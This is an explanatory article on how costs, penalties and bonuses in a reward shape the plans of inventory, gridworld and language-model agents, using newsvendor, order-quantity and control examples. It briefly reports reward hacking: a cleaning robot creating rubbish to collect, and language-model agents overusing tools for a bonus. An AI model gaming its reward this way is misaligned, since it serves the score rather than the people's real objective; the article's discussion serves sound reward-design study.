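# Reward shaping with penalties for unnecessary actions: how costs and bonuses for resource use change the behaviour of planning agents

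## What rewards, costs and bonuses tell a planning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. Reward shaping means adding bonuses and penalties to the reward, either to steer the agent's behaviour or to help it learn faster. A typical penalty applies to actions that turn out to be unnecessary, such as a delivery nobody needed or a web search whose results the agent never used. Designers also penalise waste and shortage, and some add a bonus for each unit of a resource that the agent supplies or uses. Much the same calculation applies to agents that work out a plan in advance and never learn.

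### The depot

For example, an agent that runs a parts depot decides each morning how many rubber seals to send to a workshop, before anyone knows how many the workshop will need that day. The seals spoil once unpacked, so any that the mechanics haven't fitted by closing time are thrown away. A lorry restocks the depot at weekends.

The state is the information the agent has when it decides (the day of the week, its own stock and the workshop's diary). The action is the number of seals it sends. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, for instance "send two more than the diary calls for, as long as the shelves hold that many". The agent receives its reward for the day at closing time. An episode is a run of decisions with a beginning and an end, in this case Monday to Friday. A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent.

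The agent's aim is the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \gamma^4 r_5$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 12 on Friday is worth about 7.9 on Monday morning, compared with the full 12 at γ = 1. Economists tie the factor to the interest rate. QuantEcon's *Inventory Management via Q-Learning*, a lecture on a firm that orders stock, uses γ = 0.98, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 2% per period. *Many happy returns* (2024), a simulation of platelet ordering in a London hospital's blood bank, uses γ = 1, so a shortage next month counts as much as one today.

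The agent has to plan because the return includes rewards from later days. Sending every seal on Monday may earn a high reward that day but leave none for Thursday. Since the workshop's need is uncertain, the best policy is the one with the highest average return, though a worse policy can easily do better on a given day.

### Five terms in one reward

A general training reward for the depot agent is task reward, minus action cost, minus waste cost, minus shortage cost, plus provision bonus. Write $a$ for the number of seals sent and $d$ for the number needed, and let $(x)^+$ mean $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. One day's reward is then

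$$r = v\min(a,d) \;-\; k\,\mathbf{1}\{a>0\} \;-\; w\,(a-d)^+ \;-\; s\,(d-a)^+ \;+\; b\,a$$

- The task reward pays $v$ for each seal the mechanics fit, and so favours getting repairs done.
- The action cost takes $k$ on any day the van goes out, needed or not, and so favours staying put. (A designer could charge per seal sent as well.)
- The waste cost takes $w$ for each seal in the bin, which favours sending no more than the workshop can use.
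- The shortage cost takes $s$ for each seal the workshop needed and did not get, which favours sending enough.
- The provision bonus pays $b$ for each seal sent, whether or not anyone needed it, which favours sending seals as such.

Let $v$ = 3, $k$ = 4, $w$ = 1, $s$ = 6 and $b$ = 0, and suppose the workshop turns out to need six seals. An agent that sent eight earns 18 − 4 − 2 = 12, one that sent five earns 15 − 4 − 6 = 5, and one that did not send the van earns −36.

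Published inventory problems use only some of these terms. The table compares the platelet simulation, the QuantEcon firm, and a problem from *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) in which a firm loses any sale it cannot fill from stock.

| Term | Hospital platelets | Baek's lost-sales problem | QuantEcon's firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | none | none | 1 per item sold |
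| Action cost | 225 per order, 650 per unit ordered | a charge per unit ordered, set to zero in the tests | 0.8 per order, 0.2 per item ordered |
| Waste cost | 650 per unit expired or lost, 130 per unit in stock at day's end | 1 per unit left over each period | none |
| Shortage cost | 3,250 per unit | 4 to 49 per unit | none |
| Provision bonus | none | none | none |

Holding charges fit only loosely in the waste row, because an item in stock tonight may still sell tomorrow. The bottom row is unsurprisingly empty, since ordering a unit of platelets does not in itself benefit a hospital.

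QuantEcon's firm still loses the sale when it runs out of stock, even though its entry in the shortage row is "None". The depot formula shows how the terms overlap. The number of seals fitted equals the number needed minus the number missing, so a reward of 3 per seal fitted is the same as a reward of 3 per seal needed and a penalty of 3 per seal missing. The agent can't influence how many seals the workshop needs, so a missing seal effectively costs it 3 + 6 = 9. A designer who believes the shortage cost is 6 has in effect set it 50% higher, which changes the best quantity to send because that quantity depends on the balance between shortage cost and waste cost.

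### Real expenses and learning aids

The depot's manager wants repairs finished on time and few seals thrown away. That is the true objective, even if no one has written it as a formula. The training reward is the number the agent actually maximises. Suppose the manager penalises trips and waste but forgets both the task reward and the shortage cost. The best policy under that reward is to leave the van in the garage all week, which earns the maximum score of zero. The workshop then has no seals, even though the learning algorithm has worked correctly.

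*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) recounts a textbook case of the opposite kind, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for collecting rubbish and can earn more reward by making more rubbish to collect. Because an agent can increase its reward without serving the true objective, a designer has to measure that objective separately. The platelet researchers did this by reporting the share of units wasted and the share of demand that the hospital filled from stock, as well as the daily cost.

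Costs enter the training reward for two different reasons. Some represent a real expense, and these should change the plan. A van trip uses fuel and takes up a driver's morning, so if a trip really costs 4, the agent should make fewer trips than it would if they were free. The platelet figures are of this kind and come from data from a regional medical centre in Pennsylvania.

Other costs exist only to help the agent learn. An untrained agent may try sending four seals one day and four hundred the next, so the manager might add a small penalty for any load far above the diary's figure, to spare it weeks of absurd experiments. This penalty doesn't correspond to any real expense, so the trained agent should still send such a load when it is the right one. Devidze calls this requirement invariance, meaning that any policy that is best under the modified reward must also be best under the original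 one. Designers can guarantee it by building the added rewards and penalties from a potential function, which gives each state a score.

The term "reward shaping" has no settled meaning. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, distinguish reward engineering, which creates the reward, from reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing the best policy. A few pages later, they also give "reward shaping" as the most common name for the whole activity. In this broad sense, a shaping term is anything added to the training reward to guide behaviour or speed up learning, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether it changes the best plan.

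The reward formula also does not show whether a penalty represents a real cost or is only meant to guide learning. One of the survey's examples is an agent on a grid that receives +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for landing on any other square. Suppose the agent may also give up at once for a reward of zero. Without discounting, giving up then earns more than walking to a goal more than eleven moves away. If each move drains a battery that somebody has to pay for, the agent is right to give up. If the designer added the −1 only to discourage dawdling, giving up is a mistake, but the rewards are the same in both cases. A designer can tell the cases apart by asking whether the penalty should still apply once the agent has learned its job, as a penalty for fuel use should.

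### How a cost reaches the agent

The same cost can enter a planner's calculations, a learner's training or a language model's instructions.

A planner uses a model of the problem, including its costs, to calculate which action is best. QuantEcon's firm can hold up to 20 items, and the planner knows the prices and how likely each level of demand is. It starts by assuming that every stock level is worth nothing. Then, for each stock level, it calculates the day's profit plus the discounted value of the remaining stock for each possible order, averaged over all possible demands, and keeps the best order. It repeats this with the updated values until they stop changing, which takes 623 passes. Changing one number and rerunning the calculation shows the effect of a higher delivery charge.

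A learner in the same firm doesn't know the costs or the demand. It sees only its stock, its order, the resulting profit and the next day's stock. It keeps a table that estimates the value of each order at each stock level. After each order, it moves one entry part of the way towards the profit it just received plus the discounted value of its best next order. The charge of 0.8 per order reaches the learner only as part of the profit figure, so it has to place orders to find out that ordering is expensive. If the charge changes after training, its behaviour stays the same until it trains further. Learning is also slow. QuantEcon's learner has a poor policy after 10,000 steps, and its policy still differs visibly from the planner's after a million. The two look much alike only after five million.

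Language models can learn from costs in this second way too. One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in that work, and each answer is a rollout. A scoring program or a second model gives each rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$, and the training algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

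$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes the words of rollouts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those of rollouts with a negative $A_i$ less likely, while limiting how far the model can change in one update. The group's average replaces the separate network that older methods train to predict rewards. Often the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If two answers in a group of four are right, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four get the same reward, every score is zero and the group provides no signal about the task. *RePO* (2025) aims to fix this weakness. A penalty for resource use therefore affects training only through differences within the group. If every rollout gets the same penalty, subtracting the group's average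 cancels it. If all four answers are right and differ only in resource use, the penalty alone determines their ranking.

The third route involves no training on the cost. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, includes tasks in which each tool carries a label such as "cost=3" and the instructions tell the agent to choose the path with the lowest total, but the agent receives no reward for doing so. Whether the cost changes the plan depends on how well the model reasons from what it has read, and for some time models did this poorly. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) gave models a one-off ordering problem, much like a single morning at the depot. Under one pattern of demand, the best order was 225 units when the profit margin was high and 75 when it was low. GPT-4 ordered 182 and 175 on average. Under another pattern, its high-margin order came within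 three units of the best one, but that looks like luck, since its low-margin order was almost the same and far too large.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, also adjusted little to changes in costs across 1,320 stock problems. The instructions gave the profit margin and the holding cost. These determine the critical ratio, the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and waste costs, which sets how much to supply. As that ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods in which the model had stock left over rose from 0.736 to 0.764. With a standard ordering formula using the same costs, the share rose from 0.470 to 0.597. Delivery delays prevent any method from matching the ratio exactly, so the useful comparison is the size of the increase, which was more than four times as large for the formula. GPT-5 had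 trouble choosing among priced tools in *CostBench* (2025), matching the cheapest plan in under 75% of the tasks that needed eight steps.

A language model that can write and run code can also turn the costs it reads into a calculation by writing its own planner. Baek gave several models a full mathematical statement of the lost-sales problem and up to an hour of computing time in Python, with no hints about method. On six instances small enough to solve exactly, the ordering rules from gpt-5.6-sol cost at most 0.14% more than the optimum, even when the model had to write one program for the whole class of problems without seeing the particular numbers. These results are not directly comparable with Gemini 3 Flash's, because Baek's models knew the distribution of demand and Gemini had to guess it from past sales. The Python sandbox is also not enough by itself. The older gpt-5.1 had the same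 sandbox, and the single program it wrote for the class ran 30% to 79% above the optimum on those six instances.

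## How a cost on acting changes the best plan

A planner that can calculate the best policy exactly is the cleanest place to see what an action cost does, since no learning problems get in the way. The standard example comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A robot moves around this grid:

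| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

The episode ends at either exit. The robot gets the same reward, normally −0.04, for each step it spends on any other square, so a robot that reaches the good exit after ten steps earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. There is no discounting.

Each of the robot's moves goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the robot hits a wall or the edge of the grid, it stays put. The obvious five moves (up, up, right, right, right) lead from the start to the good exit only about 33% of the time. A plan therefore has to be a policy, with a move for every square the robot might slip into.

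The most interesting square is (3,1), in column 3 of row 1. From there the robot can go straight up, which takes three moves but passes beside the bad exit, or go back past the start and around the wall, which takes seven moves if nothing goes wrong.

| Reward per step | Best policy | Average moves from (3,1) | Chance of the bad exit from (3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Take the nearest exit, even the bad one | 2.5 | 98.9% |
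| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit | 3.8 | 13.5% |
| −0.04 | Go the long way round from (3,1) | 8.4 | 2.6% |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risks at all | 10.3 | 0% |
| Above 0 | Never leave | no end | 0% |

The ranges and policies are the textbook's. The last two columns come from solving the equations for each policy.

Under the cautious policy in the fourth row, the robot at (3,2), beside the bad exit, repeatedly drives left into the wall. A slip can then carry it only up or down, not into the exit, and it takes five tries on average to get away. In the bottom right corner, it pushes against the lower edge until it slips left, which takes ten tries on average. These extra steps are worthwhile because the penalty for each step is almost zero. Once the reward per step is positive, the robot can earn an unlimited total by never exiting, so its choice of move matters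 only in the three squares from which it might fall into an exit.

### Why the plan changes in jumps

An exercise in aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, the online companion to the chapter, asks for every threshold at which the best policy changes. It includes a hint: the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the reward per step. If a step costs $c$, a policy π is worth

$$V_\pi = E_\pi - c\,N_\pi$$

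where $E_\pi$ is the average value of the exit it reaches and $N_\pi$ is the average number of moves. Changing $c$ does not change $E_\pi$ or $N_\pi$, because the robot follows the same policy and slips just as often. Each policy is thus a straight line on a graph of value against cost. The best policy is whichever line is highest, and it stays the best until another line crosses it.

From (3,1), the long way round is worth 0.948 − 8.42$c$, where $c$ is the cost per move. If the robot goes up from (3,1) and keeps its other moves the same, the value is 0.756 − 4.13$c$. The shortcut lowers the exit value by 0.19 but saves about 4.3 moves, so it is better once the cost per move exceeds about 0.045. The best plan does not change between costs of 0.028 and 0.044, even though the second is more than 50% higher.

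Solving the whole exercise gives nine thresholds, at rewards per step of about −1.650, −1.564, −0.731, −0.453, −0.085, −0.045, −0.027, −0.022 and 0. Each of the eight below zero changes the move on only one square. The nine thresholds separate ten policies, the same number as in *Making Complex Decisions* (four pictured and six others). Two figures printed there are slightly wrong. The range that begins at −0.4278 should begin at −0.4526, and the lowest threshold should be −1.6497 instead of −1.6284.

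Two sets of lecture notes on the same grid also disagree about the lowest threshold. In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) has a robot at (3,2) head for the good exit even when the reward is below −1.6284, arguing that this is better on average. The University of Waterloo's *Markov Decision Process* has it step into the bad exit. Waterloo's answer is right for every reward below −1.65, and Gao's is right only between −1.65 and −1.56.

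The best policy is the same whether the designer attaches the penalty to squares or to moves. Hahsler's *MDP*, a worked version of the grid in the programming language R, applies the −0.04 to moves between ordinary squares, so the last move into an exit has no penalty. This raises the value of every square by 0.04 and leaves the best moves unchanged. In that version, going left from (3,1) is worth 0.651 and going up is worth 0.633.

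Such a narrow gap is typical near a threshold, where two lines are about to cross. A designer who gets the cost slightly wrong there loses little on average but may get a very different plan. Suppose a step really costs 0.04 and the designer sets the cost at 0.05. The robot at (3,1) now takes the shortcut. At the real cost, this loses only about 0.02, but the chance of ending at the bad exit rises from 2.6% to 12.2%. If the true objective treats the bad exit as worse than −1, say because the robot falls down a stairwell there, the same small error causes a larger loss.

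### Speed, risk and the bad exit

A higher cost per step can't make the best plan longer. Let plan A be best at cost $c$ and plan B be best at some higher cost $c'$. Then

$$E_A - cN_A \ge E_B - cN_B \quad\text{and}\quad E_B - c'N_B \ge E_A - c'N_A$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves $(c'-c)(N_A - N_B) \ge 0$, so B takes no more moves than A on average. The first inequality then implies that B's average exit is no better than A's. The robot gets out faster in exchange for a worse average exit, which in this grid means a greater risk of the bad one.

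This argument applies to any task with a fixed penalty per step, though depending on the task, the agent might give up accuracy or the quality of the finished work for speed. A deadline can produce the same haste without any penalty. In the textbook chapter's example, a robot at (3,1) with only three steps remaining has to go straight up, while one with a hundred steps remaining has time to go left.

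The bad exit becomes attractive at a lower step cost than the lowest threshold suggests. In the bottom right corner, (4,1), the robot is directly below the bad exit, and its alternative is to go left to (3,1) and continue to the good exit. The robot should take the bad exit once the value of being at (3,1) drops below −1, which happens at a step cost of 0.453. A better planner would do the same, because by that point the remaining moves cost more than the difference between the exits. At a step cost of 1.65, even a robot at (3,2), only two moves from the good exit, prefers the bad one.

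### Whether to start at all

The robot has to walk somewhere, because standing still costs as much as moving. Many agents have another option, which is to decline the task and receive zero. An agent of this kind should attempt a task only if

$$pR > nc$$

where $p$ is the probability of success, $R$ is the prize, $n$ is the average number of steps and $c$ is the cost of each. The average has to include the failed attempts, since the agent pays for those too. With a prize of 10, a success probability of 0.6 and eight steps, the agent expects to win 6 and to pay 8$c$. It quits once a step costs more than 0.75.

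The agent that gives up on a distant goal in the previous section's +10 and −1 grid makes the same calculation, except that its success is certain and its last move carries no penalty. The calculation also applies to the textbook's robot if it is allowed to stay at home for a reward of zero. Its best route from the start has an average exit value of 0.946 and takes 6.4 moves on average, so it should stay at home if the step cost is more than about 0.15. With that option, it would never choose the bad exit on purpose. Without it, the robot heads for the bad exit at high step costs only because no other way to end the run loses less reward.

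The condition applies again at every later step, counting only the steps that remain. If each step in the eight-step task carries a penalty of 0.9, the agent shouldn't start, because the penalties would total 7.2 and the expected reward is only 6. But if it is already halfway through and the probability of success is still 0.6, it should continue, because the penalties for the remaining four steps total only 3.6. The penalties for completed steps don't affect the decision, because they stay the same whatever the agent does next.

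Being able to stop early also makes more tasks worth starting. Suppose that every attempt takes eight steps, successful or not, but that the first step reveals whether the task is hopeless. The agent then drops the hopeless ones after a single step. The average falls to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 steps, and the highest cost at which it should try rises from 0.75 to about 1.15. A designer who sees an agent abandon many tasks after one step may therefore be looking at a good policy. (A learning agent can also stop acting when this condition says it should act, but that is a fault in the learning and not in the plan.)

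### When the charge makes no difference

Suppose now that the task never ends, and that the agent pays $k$ on every step no matter what it does. With a discount factor γ below 1, the charges add up to

$$k + \gamma k + \gamma^2 k + \dots = \frac{k}{1-\gamma}$$

Every policy loses this amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For QuantEcon's firm, with γ = 0.98, a rent of 2 per day would take 2/0.02 = 100 off the value of every ordering policy, and the firm should order as before. The 0.8 it pays per order can change the ranking, because the firm can reduce its total order costs by ordering less often.

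Both conditions matter. If waiting is free, the charge falls only on acting, and it does change the plan. The same goes for a task that can end, because ending it stops the charges. An agent that leaves after $T$ steps pays

$$k\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{k}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{k}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term on the right is the constant from before, which is the same for every policy. The second is the penalty the agent avoids by finishing. A penalty of $k$ per step is therefore equivalent to a bonus of $k/(1-\gamma)$ for finishing, regardless of how the agent finishes.

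The hidden bonus also explains why the bad exit is attractive. In the grid with a discount factor of 0.9 and a charge of 0.5 per step, the bonus is 5, so the exits are in effect worth +6 and +4. An agent choosing between 4 now and 6 later should wait at most three more steps, because 6 × 0.9³ is about 4.4 and 6 × 0.9⁴ is about 3.9. If QuantEcon's firm could close down, its rent of 2 would likewise become a bonus of 100 for closing.

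As in an endless episode, the same charge at every step doesn't change the best plan in an episode of fixed length, because the agent can't alter the number of steps. The depot's week always runs from Monday to Friday, so a daily charge that applies even when the van stays in the garage doesn't affect how many seals the agent should send.

### Fixed charges and bigger batches

So far the penalty has applied to each step. A designer can also penalise each trip, each unit delivered, the square of the amount delivered, or each change in what the agent does, and these penalties lead to quite different plans. Suppose the depot has to supply a workshop with 12 litres of oil over four days. It can deliver on any of those days, and there are no deliveries before or after.

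| Charge | One load of 12 | Four loads of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 4 per trip | 4 | 16 |
| Linear: 1 per litre | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic: the square of each load | 144 | 36 |
| On changes: 1 per litre of difference from the day before | 24 | 6 |

The fixed charge favours one big load, the quadratic charge and the charge on changes favour an even spread, and the linear charge favours neither.

In practice a big load has a cost of its own, because the oil has to stand somewhere. Let the workshop use $D$ litres a day at a steady rate. Each trip costs $K$, and storing a litre costs $h$ per day. If the depot sends $Q$ litres at a time, just as the tank runs dry, it makes $D/Q$ trips a day. The tank goes from $Q$ down to zero between trips, so it holds $Q/2$ on average. The daily cost is

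$$C(Q) = \frac{KD}{Q} + \frac{hQ}{2}$$

A larger load lowers the first term and raises the second. The minimum is where the slope is zero, that is, where $KD/Q^2 = h/2$, which gives

$$Q^* = \sqrt{\frac{2KD}{h}}$$

This is the economic order quantity, which Ford Harris published in 1913. With $D$ = 4 and $h$ = 1, a charge of 2 per trip gives a load of 4 litres, once a day. Halving the number of trips requires quadrupling the charge, so at a charge of 8 the load doubles to 8 litres and the van goes out every second day.

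A charge per trip does not save oil. The workshop still uses four litres a day, so the depot sends the same total in larger loads, and the average amount in the tank rises from 2 litres to 4. For goods that spoil, like the rubber seals, larger loads could well mean more waste. A fixed charge makes sense when the designer wants fewer trips.

The load does not have to be exactly right. The two parts of the cost are equal at the best load, and a load 50% too large raises the total by only about 8%. However, the formula assumes that the depot knows the demand exactly. When demand is uncertain, a fixed load at fixed times will sometimes leave the tank dry and sometimes overfill it, so the agent needs a rule based on how much is in the tank.

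Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that the best rule is often an (s,S) rule, under which the planner orders enough to bring stock back up to $S$ when it falls to $s$ or below, and otherwise orders nothing. His proof covers many periods, with a fixed charge per order plus a price per unit, and requires the costs of holding too much or too little stock to rise at a steady or increasing rate.

Consider a single day in which the best level for the tank is 10 litres and a shortfall of $g$ litres costs $\tfrac{1}{2}g^2$. A delivery that removes the shortfall saves $\tfrac{1}{2}g^2$ and costs $K$, so it is worthwhile only if the shortfall is more than $\sqrt{2K}$. With $K$ = 2 the depot waits until the tank is 2 litres short, and with $K$ = 8 until it is 4 litres short. Each delivery brings the tank back to 10 litres, because extra litres add nothing to the charge. At least in this one-day case, a fixed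 charge lowers $s$ and leaves $S$ unchanged.

### Linear and quadratic charges

Now suppose the depot supplying the same tank pays 2 per litre sent instead of a fixed sum. It keeps sending oil as long as a little more would save over 2 per litre. That saving per litre equals the remaining shortfall in litres, so the depot stops when the tank is 2 litres below the ideal level. If the tank starts less than 2 litres short, the depot sends nothing.

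When the penalty is half the square of the amount of oil delivered, the first drops add almost nothing to it, and each further litre adds more than the last. The best delivery fills exactly half the gap, however large the gap is.

| Charge | Sent when 1 litre short | Sent when 6 litres short |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 |
| Fixed: 8 per trip | 0 | 6 |
| Linear: 2 per litre | 0 | 4 |
| Quadratic: half the square of the amount | 0.5 | 3 |

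For a designer who wants fewer unnecessary actions, the middle column is the important one. The fixed and linear charges each have a threshold below which the agent does nothing. The quadratic charge has none, so the agent still makes a small delivery for a small need. It also cuts the large and useful delivery more than either of the others does. (These effects depend on the size of the charge as well as its shape, and choosing the size is a separate problem.)

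A linear charge has no such effect if the agent has to meet a fixed demand. A charge per unit works by making the agent skip the units it values least, and an agent with a fixed demand can't skip any. In the economic order quantity model, the workshop uses 4 litres a day whatever the load, so a price of 3 per litre would add 12 to the daily cost of every possible load, and the best load would stay the same.

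Control engineers meet the same contrast when they move a machine from one place to another. Suppose a trolley at rest must travel 16 metres in 10 seconds and come to a stop, and its motor can accelerate or brake it at up to 1 m/s². Its acceleration at time $t$ is $u(t)$, which is negative during braking. Minimum-fuel control minimises the total of $|u|$, a linear penalty, while minimum-energy control minimises the total of $u^2$.

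An early push is worth more than a late one because the trolley keeps the extra speed for the rest of the trip. The value of a push therefore falls linearly over time, and becomes negative in the second half, when the trolley has to lose speed. Under the linear charge, each unit of push carries the same penalty, so the motor should accelerate at full power while the value of a push exceeds that penalty, brake at full power while the value of braking exceeds it, and stay off in between. For this trip, that means 2 seconds of full acceleration, 6 seconds of coasting at 2 metres per second and 2 seconds of full braking.

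Under the quadratic penalty, pushing slightly harder adds a penalty proportional to how hard the motor is already pushing. The best acceleration therefore follows the straight line itself, starting at 0.96, passing through zero at the halfway point and ending at −0.96.

| | Minimum fuel | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|
| Motor off for | 6 seconds | an instant |
| Top speed (metres per second) | 2 | 2.4 |
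| Total of $\lvert u\rvert$ | 4 | 4.8 |
| Total of $u^2$ | 4 | 3.07 |

The best plan depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the action. A spacecraft's thrusters burn propellant roughly in proportion to thrust, so it should fire them briefly and then coast. An electric motor's heat losses grow with the square of the current, so running it gently for longer is usually better. Designers of learning agents often use a quadratic penalty because it is smooth and easy to optimise, but it will teach an agent to act gently all the time, even if the designer wanted it to act rarely.

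### Charges on changing course

Some designers penalize the difference between one action and the next, because a machine that keeps starting and stopping wears out faster, and a robot that keeps changing direction is slow and hard to predict. Zeng, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Subgoal Graphs with Reinforcement Learning to Build a Rational Pathfinder*, list a relatively low rate of switching between actions as one of the merits of their method for steering a tracked robot.

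Suppose an agent can run either of two pumps, and switching between them costs 10. If the other pump becomes cheaper to run by 3 per hour, the agent should switch only if it expects the advantage to last more than 3 hours and 20 minutes. If it will have to switch back afterwards, it incurs the switching cost twice, so the advantage must last more than 6 hours and 40 minutes. Short-lived differences therefore no longer affect the plan, and two agents in the same situation may correctly run different pumps because they started with different ones.

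For this reason the state has to include the agent's last action. An agent that sees only today's prices can't tell whether running pump A will cost it 10 or nothing, so it can't plan around the charge.

An agent that does the same thing every day never incurs a charge on changes, so the charge doesn't make it act less. It can even cause unnecessary actions. Suppose the depot is charged 2 for each litre by which today's delivery differs from yesterday's, and missing the ideal delivery by $g$ litres still costs $\tfrac{1}{2}g^2$. Yesterday it sent 4 litres. If the ideal today is 5, it sends 4 again, which is the steadiness the designer wanted. If the workshop needs nothing today, the depot still sends 2 litres, because cutting another litre would add 2 to the charge and reduce the cost of the surplus by less than 2.

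## Supplying too much or too little

In the oil examples, the depot knew how many litres the tank was short. Deciding how many rubber seals to send is harder, because the agent doesn't know the workshop's need in advance. It will usually send too many or too few, and the best load depends on how much each mistake reduces the agent's reward.

### One more seal

Suppose the workshop is equally likely to need any number of seals from 1 to 10. Each missing seal reduces the total reward by $s$, including any lost task reward, and each surplus seal reduces it by $w$. The van trip has no penalty.

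The agent has loaded $q-1$ seals and is considering one more. If the need $D$ turns out to be at least $q$, the extra seal saves $s$. Otherwise it goes in the bin and costs $w$. The agent should therefore add it as long as

$$s\,P(D \ge q) > w\,P(D < q)$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this is the same as

$$P(D \le q-1) < \frac{s}{s+w}$$

The left side is the probability that the seals already on the van are enough, and the fraction on the right is the critical ratio. The best load is the smallest one whose probability of covering the need is at least that ratio.

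This is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before the customers arrive. Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should keep in reserve. In *AIM-Bench*, a set of stock-control tests for language models, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trace the inventory version to "Optimal Inventory Policy" (1951), by Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak.

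With a shortage cost of 4 and a waste cost of 1, the critical ratio is 0.8. Eight seals are enough on eight days out of ten, so the agent should send eight. If the costs are swapped, the ratio is 0.2 and the agent should send two.

| Seals sent | Average number missing | Average number wasted | Daily cost, shortage 4 and waste 1 | Daily cost, shortage 1 and waste 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 14.5 | 4.0 |
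| 4 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18.0 |

(A ninth seal would exactly break even in the fourth column, so 8 and 9 are equally good there.)

Doubling both costs leaves the ratio at 0.8 and the load at 8, but only if the reward has no other terms. Suppose a van trip also costs 20. At the original costs, sending nothing loses 22 a day on average and sending eight seals loses 24, so the van should not go. Doubling the other two costs while the trip stays at 20 raises these losses to 44 and 28, so the van should go.

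A ratio of 0.8 means that the workshop has enough seals on 80% of days. It still gets about 95% of the seals it needs, because it is only one or two short on the other days. No other load does better at these costs, so although 35% of the seals sent end up in the bin, this doesn't show that the agent chose badly. Keeping shortages to no more than one day in twenty requires a shortage cost at least 19 times the waste cost.

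### A charge or bonus on every unit

It is easier to count the seals on the van than the seals in the bin, so the manager might try to reduce waste by charging the agent $c$ for every seal it sends. A seal that the mechanics use now saves only $s-c$, and a surplus seal costs $w+c$. The critical ratio becomes

$$\frac{s-c}{(s-c)+(w+c)} = \frac{s-c}{s+w}$$

A bonus of $b$ per seal has the opposite effect and makes the ratio $(s+b)/(s+w)$. With a shortage cost of 4 and a waste cost of 1, the best loads are as follows.

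| Change to the reward | Critical ratio | Seals sent |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 4 per seal | 0 | none |
| Charge of 3 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Charge of 1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| No change | 0.8 | 8 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Bonus of 1 | 1 | 10 or any larger number |
| Bonus of 1.2 | 1.04 | no limit |

Once the charge reaches the shortage cost, even the first seal isn't worth sending, although the mechanics are certain to use it. No waste cost, however high, would stop the agent from sending that seal, and it would take a waste cost of 16 to bring the load down to 2.

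The difference matters most when needs vary in importance. Suppose the diary shows two jobs that will certainly need a seal. A missing seal costs 10 for the brake repair and 2 for the dripping tap. With a charge of 3 per seal, the agent skips the tap. With a waste cost, it sends both seals because neither will be wasted. Skipping the tap is correct if a seal really costs 3 to buy, but it is a mistake if the manager only wanted to reduce waste.

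A bonus changes the plan suddenly. At 0.9 per seal the agent still sends only 10, the most the workshop could need. At 1.2, every surplus seal costs 1 and earns 1.2, so a load of 10 earns 7.5 on average and a load of 1,000 earns 205.5. Only the size of the van limits the supply. (Language-model agents that earn a bonus for using tools have shown a similar kind of overuse.)

### Stock that keeps

A surplus seal is thrown away, but many goods can be used later, which makes a surplus much cheaper. For example, a unit of the hospital platelets from the first section costs 650 to order and another 650 if it expires, and a missing unit costs 3,250. If every leftover unit expired overnight, the ratio would be (3,250 − 650)/(3,250 + 650), or about 0.67, and the hospital should accept a shortage on one day in three. But platelets last for several days, and a leftover unit that a patient receives tomorrow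 costs only the 130 for a night's storage, since the hospital can order one fewer tomorrow. If every leftover unit were used this way, the ratio would be about 0.95. The best policy lies between these cases, depending on how many units expire.

The one-day ratio is therefore only an approximation for a problem that runs over many days. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon (2025) contrast the newsvendor's simple answer with the case where stock carries over, deliveries take time and unmet demand is lost. In that case, even if the pattern of demand never changes, theorists can derive only general properties of the best policy, such as ordering less when more is in stock.

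The approximation is still useful for interpreting a reward function. Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, trained two agents in a simulated supply chain, a factory and a retailer that buys from it. Holding a unit costs either agent 0.2 per day, while a missing unit costs the retailer 140 and the factory 70. The one-day ratios are 140/140.2 = 0.9986 for the retailer and 70/70.2 = 0.9972 for the factory, so both agents should almost never run out.

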